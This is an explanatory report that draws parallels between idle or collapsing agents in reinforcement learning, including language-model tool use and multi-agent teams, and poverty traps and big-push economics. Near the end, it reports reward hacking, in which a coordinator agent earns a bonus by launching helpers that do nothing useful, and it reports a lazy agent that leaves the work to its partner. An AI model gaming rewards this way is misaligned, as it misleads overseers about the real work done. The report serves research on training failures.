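Two other things make the imbalance worse. Models tend to call a tool again after a call fails, which adds tool tokens to attempts that are already going badly. The usual way of averaging also gives long attempts more weight, which turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of the batches examined.

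Yet the model didn't stop using tools. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a tool that ran code. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model without tools. The rate of tool use stayed broadly stable, but a shrinking share of the calls ran successfully. One possible reason is that the negative credit applies to every token of a call, including its code, so it can make the model worse at writing calls without much affecting how often it starts them. Repeated calls after failures would also keep the rate up.

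The proposed remedy raises the credit for tool calls until their average in each group is no longer negative, compares attempts with and without tools on the same question, and keeps retraining the model on calls from successful attempts. The remedy increased the same model's average accuracy on six tests by 3.6 percentage points.

Other training failures also look more like breakdowns than idling. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that a small model began to mix up the markers that open a tool call and end a reply, which made its calls unreadable even though it kept part of the underlying skill. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a model to look up facts in a database. The share of questions it answered correctly through the tool rose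 from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 steps, then dropped to 0 within 50 more, and the pattern recurred in four runs. The overall share of exactly correct answers also fell, from 39.5% to 0, although a model that had only gone back to answering from memory should still have answered some questions correctly.

Some models do stop calling tools. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that could zoom in on parts of an image cut its use of the tool from about 20% of attempts to about 2% within 80 training steps, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. Giving up the tool didn't stop it improving, though a model that used the tool well might have done better still. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model also gave up an image tool. A version that made its calls in text recovered from a collapse at step 200 and was calling the tool in 75% of attempts by step 800. The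 researchers caution that the image tool may have fallen out of use partly because the reward included nothing for using tools.

### When training makes tools a habit

Several 2026 studies report the opposite problem. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a model had answered correctly early in training with zero, one or two searches. Later in training, the model searched more for all of them, and the extra results sometimes misled it into a wrong answer. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a trained model ran code even for elementary arithmetic.

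The second of these papers attributes the habit to a lack of evidence. When nearly every attempt uses a tool, training rarely shows whether the model could have managed without one. The idle agent has the reverse problem, because it rarely acts and so gets little evidence of what acting would achieve. The paper's remedy requires at least two of every 16 attempts to do without tools, which works like an exploration floor for the idle option. Training then rewards tool use less when the question is easy. Compared with GRPO, this method cut tool calls by 18% to 25% and raised average scores by 7% to 10%.

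Penalizing every call is riskier. The search study includes results for an earlier method that rewards a model for using fewer calls. A small model trained this way reduced its calls most on questions that needed several searches, where it averaged 2.06 calls instead of 3.16 and its accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. On questions that normally need only one search, calls fell from 1.41 to 1.02 and accuracy hardly changed.

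More tool use can also be an improvement. As a model practised arithmetic puzzles in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), it went from less than one working tool call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose too.

These studies suggest that idling is only one of several ways training can go wrong, and probably not the usual one when models learn to use tools. Rewards for a correct final answer typically don't penalize tool calls, so a model that tries a tool and fails often scores no lower than one that never tried. If wrong answers are penalized, however, a failed attempt scores lower than doing nothing from the start. Only two of the eight tool studies clearly report that a model almost stopped calling a tool, and in one of them the model's accuracy rose over the same period.

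That count can't be used to estimate how often idling happens, because researchers tend to write papers about runs that failed in interesting ways, and most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Developers who want to know about their own models would also need to record more than the rate of tool use, which barely changed in the mathematics experiment while the calls were failing.

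## How large a push is needed, and does its effect last?

The Egyptian trial was unusual because it compared two sizes of transfer. Researchers more often test one kind of help and then follow people for years after it ends.

Help can be a one-off transfer, such as a cow for a household or a set of worked examples for an agent. It can be continuing support, such as a monthly payment or an exploration floor, which works only while someone keeps it going. Or it can be a lasting change in payoffs, such as a road that makes farming more profitable or a lower reward for idling.

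### What should happen when the help ends

A lasting change in payoffs could work under all three explanations of idleness, so its success doesn't distinguish between them. A one-off transfer is more informative if researchers also follow a similar group that received nothing.

| Explanation | People who got the transfer | People who got nothing | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | Keep rising if they passed the threshold, slide back if not | Stay poor | Lasts or grows after a large enough transfer |
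| Slow progress | Keep their gains | Catch up | Closes because the second group rises |
| Payoffs or fixed traits | Slide back | Stay where they were | Closes because the first group falls |

The same predictions apply when ongoing support ends, but they depend on the wealth or skill that people or agents have on the last day of support.

A shrinking gap therefore means little until we know which group moved.

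### Six countries, three years

*A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) tested graduation programmes with 10,495 people in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. When the programmes ended, participants were better off in ten areas, including assets, income, food security and health. Eight of the ten gains remained three years after participants had received their assets.

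Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that helped run the trials, reports that long-run benefits exceeded costs in five of the six countries, but this depends on the gains continuing. Barker, Karlan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia* that the first three years of benefits did not cover the costs in any of the six. Later surveys in India and Ethiopia found very different outcomes in the two countries.

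### Ten years in India

In *Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2020) followed 978 very poor households in West Bengal. The researchers chose 514 of them at random to be offered help from a charity. Households that accepted could choose, for example, two cows, four goats or stock for a small shop. They also received a weekly allowance for 30 to 40 weeks and a weekly visit from a trainer for 18 months. After that, the charity had almost no contact with them.

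The table gives average consumption per person per day and average household income per month, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

| Years after the transfer | Consumption, no offer | Consumption, offer | Income, no offer | Income, offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.80 | $2.00 | $144 | $170 |
| 3 | $2.20 | $2.50 | $271 | $313 |
| 7 | $2.40 | $3.10 | $412 | $617 |
| 10 | $2.90 | $3.53 | $497 | $680 |

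The gap grew for seven years and then stayed about the same. Only 266 of the 514 households accepted the offer, and the averages include the households that declined. If those households gained nothing, the ones that accepted gained nearly twice as much as the average gains in the table.

We would expect a growing gap if the transfer had carried people over a threshold. But the trap explanation also implies that the comparison group would stay poor, and its consumption more than doubled from $1.35 a day. Banerjee and colleagues write that the pattern fits either an escape from a trap or a lasting effect without one, and that only a longer follow-up could show whether the households had reached a permanently higher level.

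The main source of the extra income also changed over time. At 18 months, the households that got the offer were richer mainly because they owned the animals. By year 3 they had started other small businesses, and by year 7 family members who had moved away for work were earning much more than their counterparts in the comparison group. By year 10, money sent home by migrants mattered even more, and the gap in assets had fallen to less than half its year-7 size. A researcher who measured only assets would have concluded that the effect was fading, although the gap in consumption had barely changed.

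The animals may have mattered mostly as a source of money for migration. Migration has an upfront cost, and the families that received help went to more distant cities and stayed longer. If there was a threshold, it may therefore have been the cost of the journey rather than the price of a cow.

### Ethiopia, where the others caught up

The Ethiopian programme gave poor households in Tigray a choice of 16 sheep or goats, two oxen, two beehives or goods to trade. Training and coaching lasted two years. Public lotteries decided which of the 925 households took part, and all the winners accepted.

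After three years, the results looked much like India's. Households in the programme consumed 18% more per person than the others, but by year 7 the difference was down to 9%.

Barker and colleagues show that the gap in assets narrowed because the comparison group gained faster. They measured assets in standard deviations, which compare a change with how much households differed at the start. Between years 3 and 7, the households in the programme gained another 0.12 standard deviations and the comparison group gained 0.64, so the gap fell from 0.95 to 0.43. The value of the livestock that programme households owned hardly changed, from $2,469 in year 3 to $2,449 in year 7. In the comparison group, the share of households in which everyone had enough to eat every day rose from 34% at the start to 83%.

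This is the slow-progress pattern, because the programme gave people early what many of their neighbours later got without it. In Uganda, too, young adults who received cash were ahead after two and four years, but the comparison group had caught up by year nine.

Barker and colleagues found no sign that programme households had closed the gap themselves by spending money locally or sharing it. Comparison households within 200 metres of a programme household owned less livestock, perhaps because the animals competed for pasture.

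The trap explanation could still be correct, because general economic growth can remove a threshold, as a rise in productivity did in the growth model described earlier. The Tigray households might have been trapped in 2010 and free a few years later because the economy around them had improved. The trial can't exclude this, but it shows that most of the households did not need a push to make progress over those seven years.

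It is hard to say why India was different. Few people migrate from Tigray, so households there mostly couldn't raise their earnings that way. Selection may matter too, because about half of the Indian households turned the offer down, and those may have been the ones with the least use for it. In Ethiopia, such households took the animals and lowered the average effect. The two programmes had similar results after three years but very different results after seven, so a three-year follow-up is too short to distinguish a lasting effect from a temporary one.

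### Goats alone in Ghana

Graduation programmes combine several kinds of help, so it is difficult to know which parts supplied the push. *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program to Build Sustainable Income for the Very Poor* (Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Ghana that tested parts of the package separately. One group received only the productive asset, goats, and another received only a savings account with a deposit collection service. The goats alone did not match the effects of the full programme and had no lasting impact. The savings account matched those effects, but only for a short time.

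One explanation is that goats alone were too small a push to get people past a threshold. The full programme also supported living costs, so people were less likely to have to sell or eat the animals. Another explanation, which doesn't require a threshold, is that training and coaching raised people's earning power, while the goats left it unchanged.

Karlan and colleagues cite two programmes which suggest that a shortage of assets was probably not the only thing holding people back. One, tested in a trial, offered strong psychological and social support but no lump sum of cash, and did about as well as the full version. The other, a village-wide programme focused on saving and behaviour, transferred almost nothing and still had strong effects.

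A cheaper programme in rural Ethiopia combined training and savings groups with a transfer worth $374, in cash or poultry. According to *Can a light touch graduation model enhance livelihood outcomes* (2023), it led to some increases in assets, savings and cash income after three years. So a modest push can have an effect that lasts three years.

### Why a lasting effect does not prove a threshold

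Training can raise the level at which a household settles, even without pushing it past a threshold. In the earlier example where people save 10% of output however rich they are, capital settles at 1 from any starting point. If training makes the household 20% more productive, capital and output both settle at 1.44 instead, leaving the household permanently 44% better off.

The gift of 2 units in that example was slow to wear away. The table adds training to it.

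| Help | Capital after ten years | Where capital finally settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Gift only | 2.1 | 1 |
| Gift and training | 2.3 | 1.44 |

A survey after ten years would show large effects from both the gift and the training, with little to indicate that only the training's effect will last.

The Indian trial seems to have had a lasting effect without the pattern a threshold should produce. The transition curve Karlan and colleagues drew for the households that had received assets lay below the diagonal everywhere, meaning that at every starting level, households owned fewer productive assets on average three years later. Yet their consumption advantage over the comparison group was still growing, as the families found other ways to earn.

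A fading effect doesn't disprove a threshold, since the effect of a transfer too small to reach the threshold would also fade. A better test is whether larger transfers have lasting effects when smaller ones don't, and whether the comparison group remains as poor as it was.

### Teaching an agent by example

An agent's nearest equivalent to a graduation programme is supervised training, in which it learns to copy examples of the task done well. A single round of supervised training before a switch to training by reward is like a one-off transfer, while repeated rounds are like continuing support.

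*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* includes both versions. The researchers trained two small language models on 300 requests that required several tool calls. A model earned its reward only if it completed the whole interaction. The table shows average test scores out of 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
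| Examples only | 16.75 | 20 |
| Reward only | 0 | 1.5 |
| Examples first, then reward | 17.25 | 0 |
| Correct solutions mixed in with the model's own attempts | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hints during the attempts | 0 | 0.75 |
| Examples between rounds of reward training | 20 | 23.25 |
| The same, plus written reviews of the attempts | 25.75 | 19.5 |

The one-off transfer worked for one model but not for the other, Qwen3-1.7B. That model learned from the examples and for a while did better under reward training than it had without them, but then its score fell to 0. A different set of examples produced the same two results, 17.25 and 0.

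Continuing support worked for both. When every attempt at a request failed, the researchers added the correct solution to the next round of supervised training. They ran these rounds less often as training went on. They did not report stopping the rounds completely while continuing reward training, so we don't know whether the models could eventually have managed without them.

Temporary hints did not help. The model saw a hint while it produced an attempt, but the researchers removed the hint before updating the model so that it would not learn to depend on hints. Training therefore treated the attempt as something the model would have written unaided, which often wasn't true. Mixing in correct solutions causes a similar mismatch. The researchers think these mismatches change the model's behaviour too quickly and destabilise training.

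These models failed by garbling their tool calls, not by choosing a safe idle option, and they kept much of their ability. When tested with a different tool-call format, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 24.75 after its collapse, close to the 26 it had scored before any training. The experiment therefore shows that later reward training can undo one-off help, but not that a model returns to idling.

Learning from examples alone also hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance in the unfamiliar format, where it scored 0, apparently because it had come to depend on the format it had copied. Written reviews of its attempts reduced the harm, raising its score to 12.

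The researchers did not vary the number of examples, which they list as a limitation, so the experiment can't show how large a push these models needed.

### Giving an agent someone else's experience

Some agents learn from a store of past experience, called a replay buffer, as well as from what they have just done. A trainer can fill this buffer with experience from another source. The agent can learn from it that a reward exists, without having to copy what it finds there.

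Colas and colleagues did this for the car in the valley. They loaded a DDPG agent's buffer with everything recorded by the search method that ignores reward and usually finds the flag within a few attempts. Much of this experience was poor driving, because the method searches for variety, but it also included successes that the agent might otherwise never have seen. The combined method did better than the best version of DDPG on its own, for both the car and the two-legged runner.

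Whether this counts as a one-off transfer depends on the size of the buffer, which held the most recent million steps. The car trained for at most 500,000 steps, so the borrowed successes remained available to it throughout. The runner trained for up to two million, long enough for its own experience to replace the borrowed experience. Its advantage may therefore have lasted after the borrowed experience was gone, although the runner earned reward at every step and was never at much risk of idling.

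Timing probably matters too. When another team switched stuck DDPG agents to data from perfect play, the agents stayed stuck. Colas and colleagues loaded the buffer before DDPG began to learn, and so before it could get stuck.

### Making the task easier for a while

Making the task easier raises the average reward for trying, even before the agent's skill improves. In the worked model with a floor of 0.02 and some forgetting, the stuck agent has a skill of 0.17 and tries 2% of the time. Suppose a trainer makes every attempt 30 percentage points more likely to succeed, and practice on the easier version builds the same skill. An attempt then earns 2.7 points on average, compared with 1 for idling, so the agent begins to try more often.

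After two time units, the agent is trying almost 40% of the time, but its skill is only 0.19. If the trainer restores the original difficulty then, the agent gives up again. After three time units, it is trying 83% of the time with a skill of 0.23. Attempts at the original task would still earn less than idling, but the agent practises so much that its skill passes 0.3 before it gives up.

The trainer can therefore end the help slightly before the real task is worth attempting. The length of the help matters in the same way as the size of a gift. A trainer who checked only the agent's skill would see little difference between 0.19 and 0.23 and might stop too soon.

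Trainers can use a recording of one success to create a series of easier tasks. The agent starts a few steps before the end of the recording, where success is likely. Once it succeeds reliably, the trainers move the starting point further back, until the agent can do the whole task. This method, called the backward algorithm, helped agents learn a video game in which earlier agents had stood still.

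### Exploration bonuses and the game Pitfall

In the Atari game Pitfall, a character runs through 255 jungle rooms containing 32 treasures, and many actions lose a few points. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that ordinary reward-trained agents scored zero or below. The agents learned a policy that "effectively does nothing", either standing still or moving back and forth near the start.

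This is one of the clearest cases of an agent settling on an idle option. Standing still scores 0 and early exploration usually scores less, but the best possible score is 112,000, so the rewards favoured skilled play over idling.

The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Such bonuses had helped in other games, but no agent using one had scored above zero on Pitfall under the standard test conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons.

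One is that the bonus is a form of support that ends by itself, since a place is unfamiliar only for the first few visits. In what they call detachment, an agent might explore half of one maze, then wander into another and use up the bonus there. The unexplored half of the first maze would still offer a bonus, but the path to it no longer would, and the agent might have forgotten the way.

The other is derailment, in which an agent's random exploratory moves stop it from getting back to a promising place. If the route takes 100 exact moves and 5% of the agent's moves go wrong at random, it completes the route only about once in 170 attempts. Less randomness would make the return easier, but the agent would explore less when it arrived.

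Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game, and only then takes random actions. It adds any new place it reaches to the archive. This produces recordings of successful play, and a second stage uses the backward algorithm to train an agent that can cope with random disturbances.

The method in *Go-Explore* averaged 59,494 points on Pitfall. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) raised this to 102,571 in *First return, then explore*. Both versions were given the character's position and the room number, which the search used to decide whether a place was new. Without this information, the later version averaged 6,954, slightly above the average human score of 6,463.

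The gap between 6,954 and 102,571 shows how much the size of a push can depend on information. The rewards were the same in both cases, but one search was better at recognising when it had found somewhere new, so it produced better recordings.

These results rule out the payoff explanation for Pitfall, but they don't show a threshold, because nobody gave idle agents a range of weaker recordings to find the point at which they would return to doing nothing. Slow progress is also possible in principle, though earlier methods had failed on such games with up to 22 billion frames of experience.

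An experiment with a simulated robot arm compares the archive and a bonus more directly. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf to earn any reward. An agent with an exploration bonus used the same description of places as Go-Explore and trained for a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search. It never found the reward because it never learned to grasp the object reliably. Agents trained on Go-Explore's recordings succeeded in 99% of trials.

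Language-model agents can have the opposite problem, exploring when they already know enough. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) let models that operate phone apps try alternative actions before committing to one. Scores fell in 8 of 12 combinations of model and training method. They then designed a bonus based on how much a new observation should help with later decisions, with a small deduction because exploring takes time. The bonus stops favouring exploration when the model has the information it needs, not simply when a place has become familiar. They report improvements of 20% to 60% over existing methods. These models were not idle to begin with, so the result provides little evidence about how to get an idle model to act again.

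### What a trainer can do that a charity can't

Go-Explore depends on returning an agent to an earlier state and letting it try again from there, but no charity can return a family to the season before a drought. If a push fails on one copy of an agent, the trainer loses only computing time, whereas a family may have spent years tending animals that it then had to sell.

The ability to return to an earlier moment is mostly limited to simulations. A robot in a real building can't do this, and an agent that deals with real customers can't undo a bad week, so the people who train such agents are in a position closer to the charity's.

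Comparison groups are also easier to maintain with agents. In Bangladesh, fairness required that untreated households become eligible for the programme after four years, so researchers lost their comparison group just as the long-run results were becoming interesting. With agents, researchers can leave a copy idle for as long as they need. Copies also don't compete with each other for resources, as households may for pasture.

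Trainers can change payoffs almost at will because reward points cost nothing to issue, whereas a government that wants to subsidise work has to find the money. Trainers have removed a humanoid's bonus for staying upright and replaced a language model's option to decline with a report of its confidence. But a changed reward can teach the wrong behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns points for getting closer to a coffee machine. It may get stuck in a dead end near the machine or knock over furniture on the way.

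A temporary gain is also worth more to a household than to someone training an agent. The trainer usually cares only about the finished agent, so a push that wears off before training ends has achieved nothing. A household benefits in every year that it eats better, even if its neighbours later catch up. Barker and colleagues assumed that the Ethiopian programme's gain in consumption would keep shrinking and disappear after year 16. They still estimated the benefits at about 97% of the cost, though the true figure could be less than half the cost or more than twice the cost.

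## When many agents must change together

The help described so far went to one household or agent at a time. That makes sense if the reward for trying depends mainly on the recipient's own wealth or skill, but sometimes the reward also depends on what others do. A factory needs customers who earn their wages elsewhere, and an agent in a team can fail because its partner isn't ready to cooperate.

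### A shoe factory without customers

In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) considered a region of 100 to 110 million people, of whom 20 to 25 million had too little work on the land. Suppose an investor moves 20,000 of them into a large shoe factory. If they spent all their wages on shoes, they would buy 90% of the factory's output, assuming a 10% profit. But they mostly want other things, and their neighbours are too poor to buy the remaining shoes.

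If a million people instead go to work in many industries that make goods workers buy, the workers in each industry become customers of the others. The factories can then survive together, though any one of them would have failed alone.

Training workers poses a similar problem. A firm that pays to train its workers loses the money if they leave for another firm, so private firms train too few people, although industry as a whole would benefit from more training. Rosenstein-Rodan therefore wanted a single trust, backed by governments, to plan the region's new industries as if they were one huge firm.

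### The argument in numbers

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny turned this argument into a model in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989). Their model economy has many sectors, each making one good, and people spend the same amount on each good. The following numbers are invented.

Each sector has 100 workers. A worker producing by hand makes one unit and earns 1 by selling it. One firm in each sector can build a factory, which needs 20 workers as a fixed cost. Each further worker makes 2 units. People dislike factory work, so the firm has to pay each worker 1.5. It can't charge more than 1 per unit, because hand producers would undercut it.

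If nobody else has built a factory, income is 100 per sector, so a lone factory can sell 100 units. Each unit costs 0.75 in wages, which leaves 25 to cover a fixed cost of 20 × 1.5 = 30. The firm would lose 5, so it doesn't build the factory.

If every sector builds a factory, each factory employs all 100 workers in its sector. Twenty of them cover the fixed cost and the other 80 make 160 units. Each factory sells these for 160, pays 150 in wages and makes a profit of 10. The factories are profitable with the same technology as before because their customers are richer.

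The table shows what happens in between.

| Share of sectors with a factory | Income per sector | Profit of each factory |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | −5 |
| 25% | 109 | −2.9 |
| 50% | 120 | 0 |
| 75% | 136 | 4 |
| 100% | 160 | 10 |

Factories lose money and close when fewer than half of the sectors have them, but once more than half do, the remaining sectors have a reason to build. Income rises by 60% from the lower stable state to the higher one, but most of the increase only compensates people for work they dislike, and the real gain is the profit of 10.

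### Why the wage premium matters

Without the wage premium, the model has only one stable state. Suppose factories pay the ordinary wage of 1 and have a fixed cost of 60 workers. A lone factory sells 100 units, which take 50 workers to make, so it loses 10. If every sector builds a factory, only 40 workers per sector are left to make goods. They produce 80 units, and each factory loses 20.

In this version, a factory adds to other firms' sales only when its owners spend their profits. A factory that loses money makes its owners poorer and reduces other firms' sales, so if one factory can't break even, many can't either.

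The premium changes this because a factory that loses money can still increase demand for other firms' goods. The lone factory in the earlier example loses 5, but it pays its 70 workers a total of 35 more than they would otherwise have earned. Total income rises by 30, and people spend most of that in other sectors. The investor bears the loss and has no reason to count the benefit to other firms.

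Murphy and colleagues describe two other ways to get the same result. Factories may cost money now and raise incomes later, or they may share something expensive, such as a railway, that pays for itself only if many firms use it.

Trade weakens the argument, since a factory that can export doesn't need local customers. Murphy and colleagues reply that most industrial goods were sold at home. In fast-growing countries with more than 20 million people, domestic demand accounted for 72% to 74% of the growth in industrial output between the early 1950s and early 1970s. Even in South Korea, known for its exports, the figure was 53%. These figures don't show whether the factories would have failed without local buyers. The railway version avoids the objection, because exporters need railways too.

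### Pushes on whole regions

This kind of trap is hard to test because there are few countries and regions to compare, and a large programme usually changes many things at once. Bandiera and colleagues say the direct evidence is limited.

The best-known case is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which brought large investments in infrastructure and industry to a poor part of the United States from 1933. In a 2014 study of its long-run effects, Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found that farm employment rose and then fell back when the programme ended, but manufacturing employment kept growing. We would expect this if the region had passed a threshold in manufacturing, where firms benefit from being near other firms.

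However, Kline and Moretti also estimated that losses elsewhere in the country completely offset the gains from this clustering. The programme still raised national output, because the infrastructure was useful in itself. Anyone studying only the valley would have mistaken relocated industry for growth.

Italy's 1950 to 1992 programme for its poorer south had a similar but milder problem. Twenty years after it ended, employment in manufacturing and services was still 28% higher in the places that received money. Losses in other regions cancelled about half of the direct gains, but the remaining gains still exceeded the programme's cost.

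Garg (2025), a study of India's industrial zones reviewed by Bandiera and colleagues, comes closer to testing for two stable states. It used a model to calculate which levels of industry could sustain themselves in each local area. The zones made an area 38% more likely to leave the low-industry state. This shift accounted for about a third of the new jobs, and the rest came from direct improvements such as better infrastructure. The split depends on the model, because nobody can observe the state an area would have reached without its zone.

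An experiment in Kenya tested whether new customers help other people's businesses. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to poor households, a total of more than 15% of the local economy. Nearby households that received nothing gained almost as much as those that did. Each dollar raised local income by an estimated $2.50 to $2.80, and prices hardly rose, apparently because many small businesses had been idle for lack of customers. So the spillover that Rosenstein-Rodan described can be large. For a trap to exist, the spillover must also be strong enough to keep factories going after the money stops, which the experiment didn't test.

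### The dispute over aid

Jeffrey Sachs revived the case for a big push in *The End of Poverty* (2005). He argued that much of Africa was too poor to save its way out of poverty, and that rich countries should pay for health, farming, roads and schools all at once. William Easterly replied in 2006 that the countries that were poorest in 1950 had since grown about as fast as the others. He also found that sudden take-offs were rare and did not usually follow a surge in aid.

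The Millennium Villages Project, which Sachs helped lead, tried the combined approach at sites in ten African countries. It began without comparison villages. Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes then showed that some of its early gains, such as the spread of mobile phones, had also occurred in the surrounding regions.

In 2018, a team that included Sachs published a final evaluation that compared the project villages with villages chosen afterwards. The project villages did better on 30 of 40 measures, especially in farming and health, but the evaluation found no clear effect on poverty as measured by consumption. A separate study in northern Ghana, which had comparison villages from the start, found that the project fell well short of its goals.

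These results count against the claim that a few years of combined aid can free a village from poverty. They are weaker evidence about national pushes, since a village is too small to support many industries. Easterly's growth figures are more relevant to whole countries, though they have the usual limits of averages.

### When a teammate is already good

Agents that learn as a team often share one reward, such as the number of goals their side scores. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem that can result. One agent learns something useful, and the other then stops exploring because its mistakes hinder the first and lower the team's reward.

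Their example is a football team of two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the better player scores with 40% of shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.3 fewer goals on average. Training therefore teaches the weaker player to stop shooting, so that player never gets the practice that would make it better.

The partner's skill acts like a higher payoff for idling. In the worked model, raising the idle payoff from 1 to 5 raises the break-even skill from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent that would have learned the task without a partner can become idle because the partner learned faster.

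Sunehag and colleagues tested several remedies in small maze games. In one game, two agents fetched objects from the far side of a map, and the team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. On the hardest map, both agents had to share a narrow corridor, so a clumsy agent could block a skilled one.

Their main remedy splits the estimate of the team's future reward into a part for each agent, based on what that agent can see. Across seven tasks, this did much better than having one controller choose both agents' actions or letting each agent learn separately from the team's reward. But on the map with one corridor, one agent still became lazy. The problem disappeared when both agents used the same neural network, with a label identifying each agent's role. Each agent could then use what the other had learned from practice, so an idle agent no longer stayed unskilled.

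### A safe action while partners are clumsy

A team can also settle for less reward than it could get when both agents are equally good. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time and both receive the reward shown in the table. The action names were added for this report.

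| First agent's action | Partner plays ambitious | Partner plays middle | Partner plays safe | Average if the partner plays at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Middle | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Safe | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The highest reward is 11, which the agents get when both choose the ambitious action. But early in training each agent's partner acts almost at random, so the safe action has by far the highest average reward, and both agents learn to choose it. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through these averages and reports that two common policy-gradient methods settled on the pair of safe actions, for a reward of 5.

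Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, because each agent judges an action by how well it works with all of its partner's actions, including those the partner will later abandon. It resembles the hot stove effect, except that the early evidence is accurate, since the ambitious action does work badly with an unskilled partner.

In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, each agent has one safe action and two risky ones. If both play safe, they get 2. Two of the four combinations of risky actions earn 10, and the other two incur a penalty. Against a partner who chooses at random, the safe action has the highest expected payoff when the penalty is larger than 8.

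The results in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) fit this calculation. With no penalty, standard methods scored the maximum of 250 points over repeated play. With a penalty of 25 or more, they scored 50, which is what two agents get by always playing safe. A version that updates optimistically, giving less weight to results that are worse than expected, scored 250 at every penalty tested.

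Optimism helps here because the bad results come from the partner's clumsiness, which is temporary. Ignoring bad results is a mistake if they come from the task itself, as in the earlier example where an agent kept taking an action that sometimes lost 100 points.

Claus and Boutilier had already found that agents in the penalty game did badly when they assumed their partner would cooperate, because two combinations of actions were equally good and the agents often aimed for different ones. They did better when they also considered their partner's past actions.

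### Language models that leave the work to a partner

Developers now train teams of language models too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. The agents take turns, and both receive the same reward for a correct final answer.

After training, the second agent often wrote nothing or repeated what the planner had written. Zhang and colleagues measured the second agent's influence by blocking the model's access to one message at a time and checking how much the next message changed. This influence fell almost to zero as training went on.

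The idle agent could have done the work, since both agents were the same model with different instructions, but training gave it little incentive to. A similar setup, a shared network with role labels, had fixed laziness in the maze game.

Zhang and colleagues blame the way the training method divides the credit for each turn by the number of turns. If a correct answer takes two turns, each turn gets twice as much credit as in a correct answer that takes four. This favours short exchanges, in which one agent does little. When the answer is wrong, the division also makes the penalty per turn twice as large, contrary to their claim that short exchanges are penalised less. The overall effect therefore depends on how often short exchanges succeed.

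They removed the division, rewarded each agent for messages that influenced the next step, and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| One model working alone | 46.2 |
| Team with the original method | 41.0 |
| Team with all three changes | 50.0 |
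| Without the option to start again | 47.2 |
| Without removing the division | 45.0 |
| Without the reward for influence | 43.6 |

The original team did worse than a single model, so idling hurt its performance. Without the option to start again, the improved team did only slightly better than the single model. The main effect of getting both agents to work was to remove a disadvantage of having a team, and much of the remaining gain came from a new ability to recover from mistakes. Two of the tests are small, so some of these differences amount to only a few questions.

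A different remedy is to reward an agent only for what it adds. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained a "Thinker" that writes reasoning and a "Solver" that gives the answer. They also had the Solver answer without the Thinker's help. The Thinker gets positive credit if the Solver is right only with help, negative credit if it is right only without help, and no credit if it is right both times.

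On a test of 500 problems, this raised the scores of four models by 1 to 2.2 points compared with a shared reward. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a smaller test, one model rose from 25% to 35% while another fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used more computing power, so the comparison isn't quite even.

This kind of credit stops an idle Thinker from earning rewards for the Solver's work, but it doesn't teach the Thinker what to do instead. If none of its attempts helps, its average credit stays at zero.

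Other methods focus on identifying which agent was responsible for the outcome. In *The Trace Is the State* (2026), the trainer replaces one earlier message and lets the rest of the team continue from there, which is possible because the written record contains everything the agents knew. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) rewrites the instructions of the agent that caused a failure, without changing the models.

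Rewarding activity can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes coordinating agents that earn a bonus for running several helpers at once. A coordinator can collect the bonus by starting helpers that do nothing useful. The developers of the Kimi models added a second reward to discourage this, and they phase out the bonus as training proceeds. The bonus therefore encourages teamwork early in training, but later the coordinator benefits from helpers only if they are useful.

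### One at a time or all together

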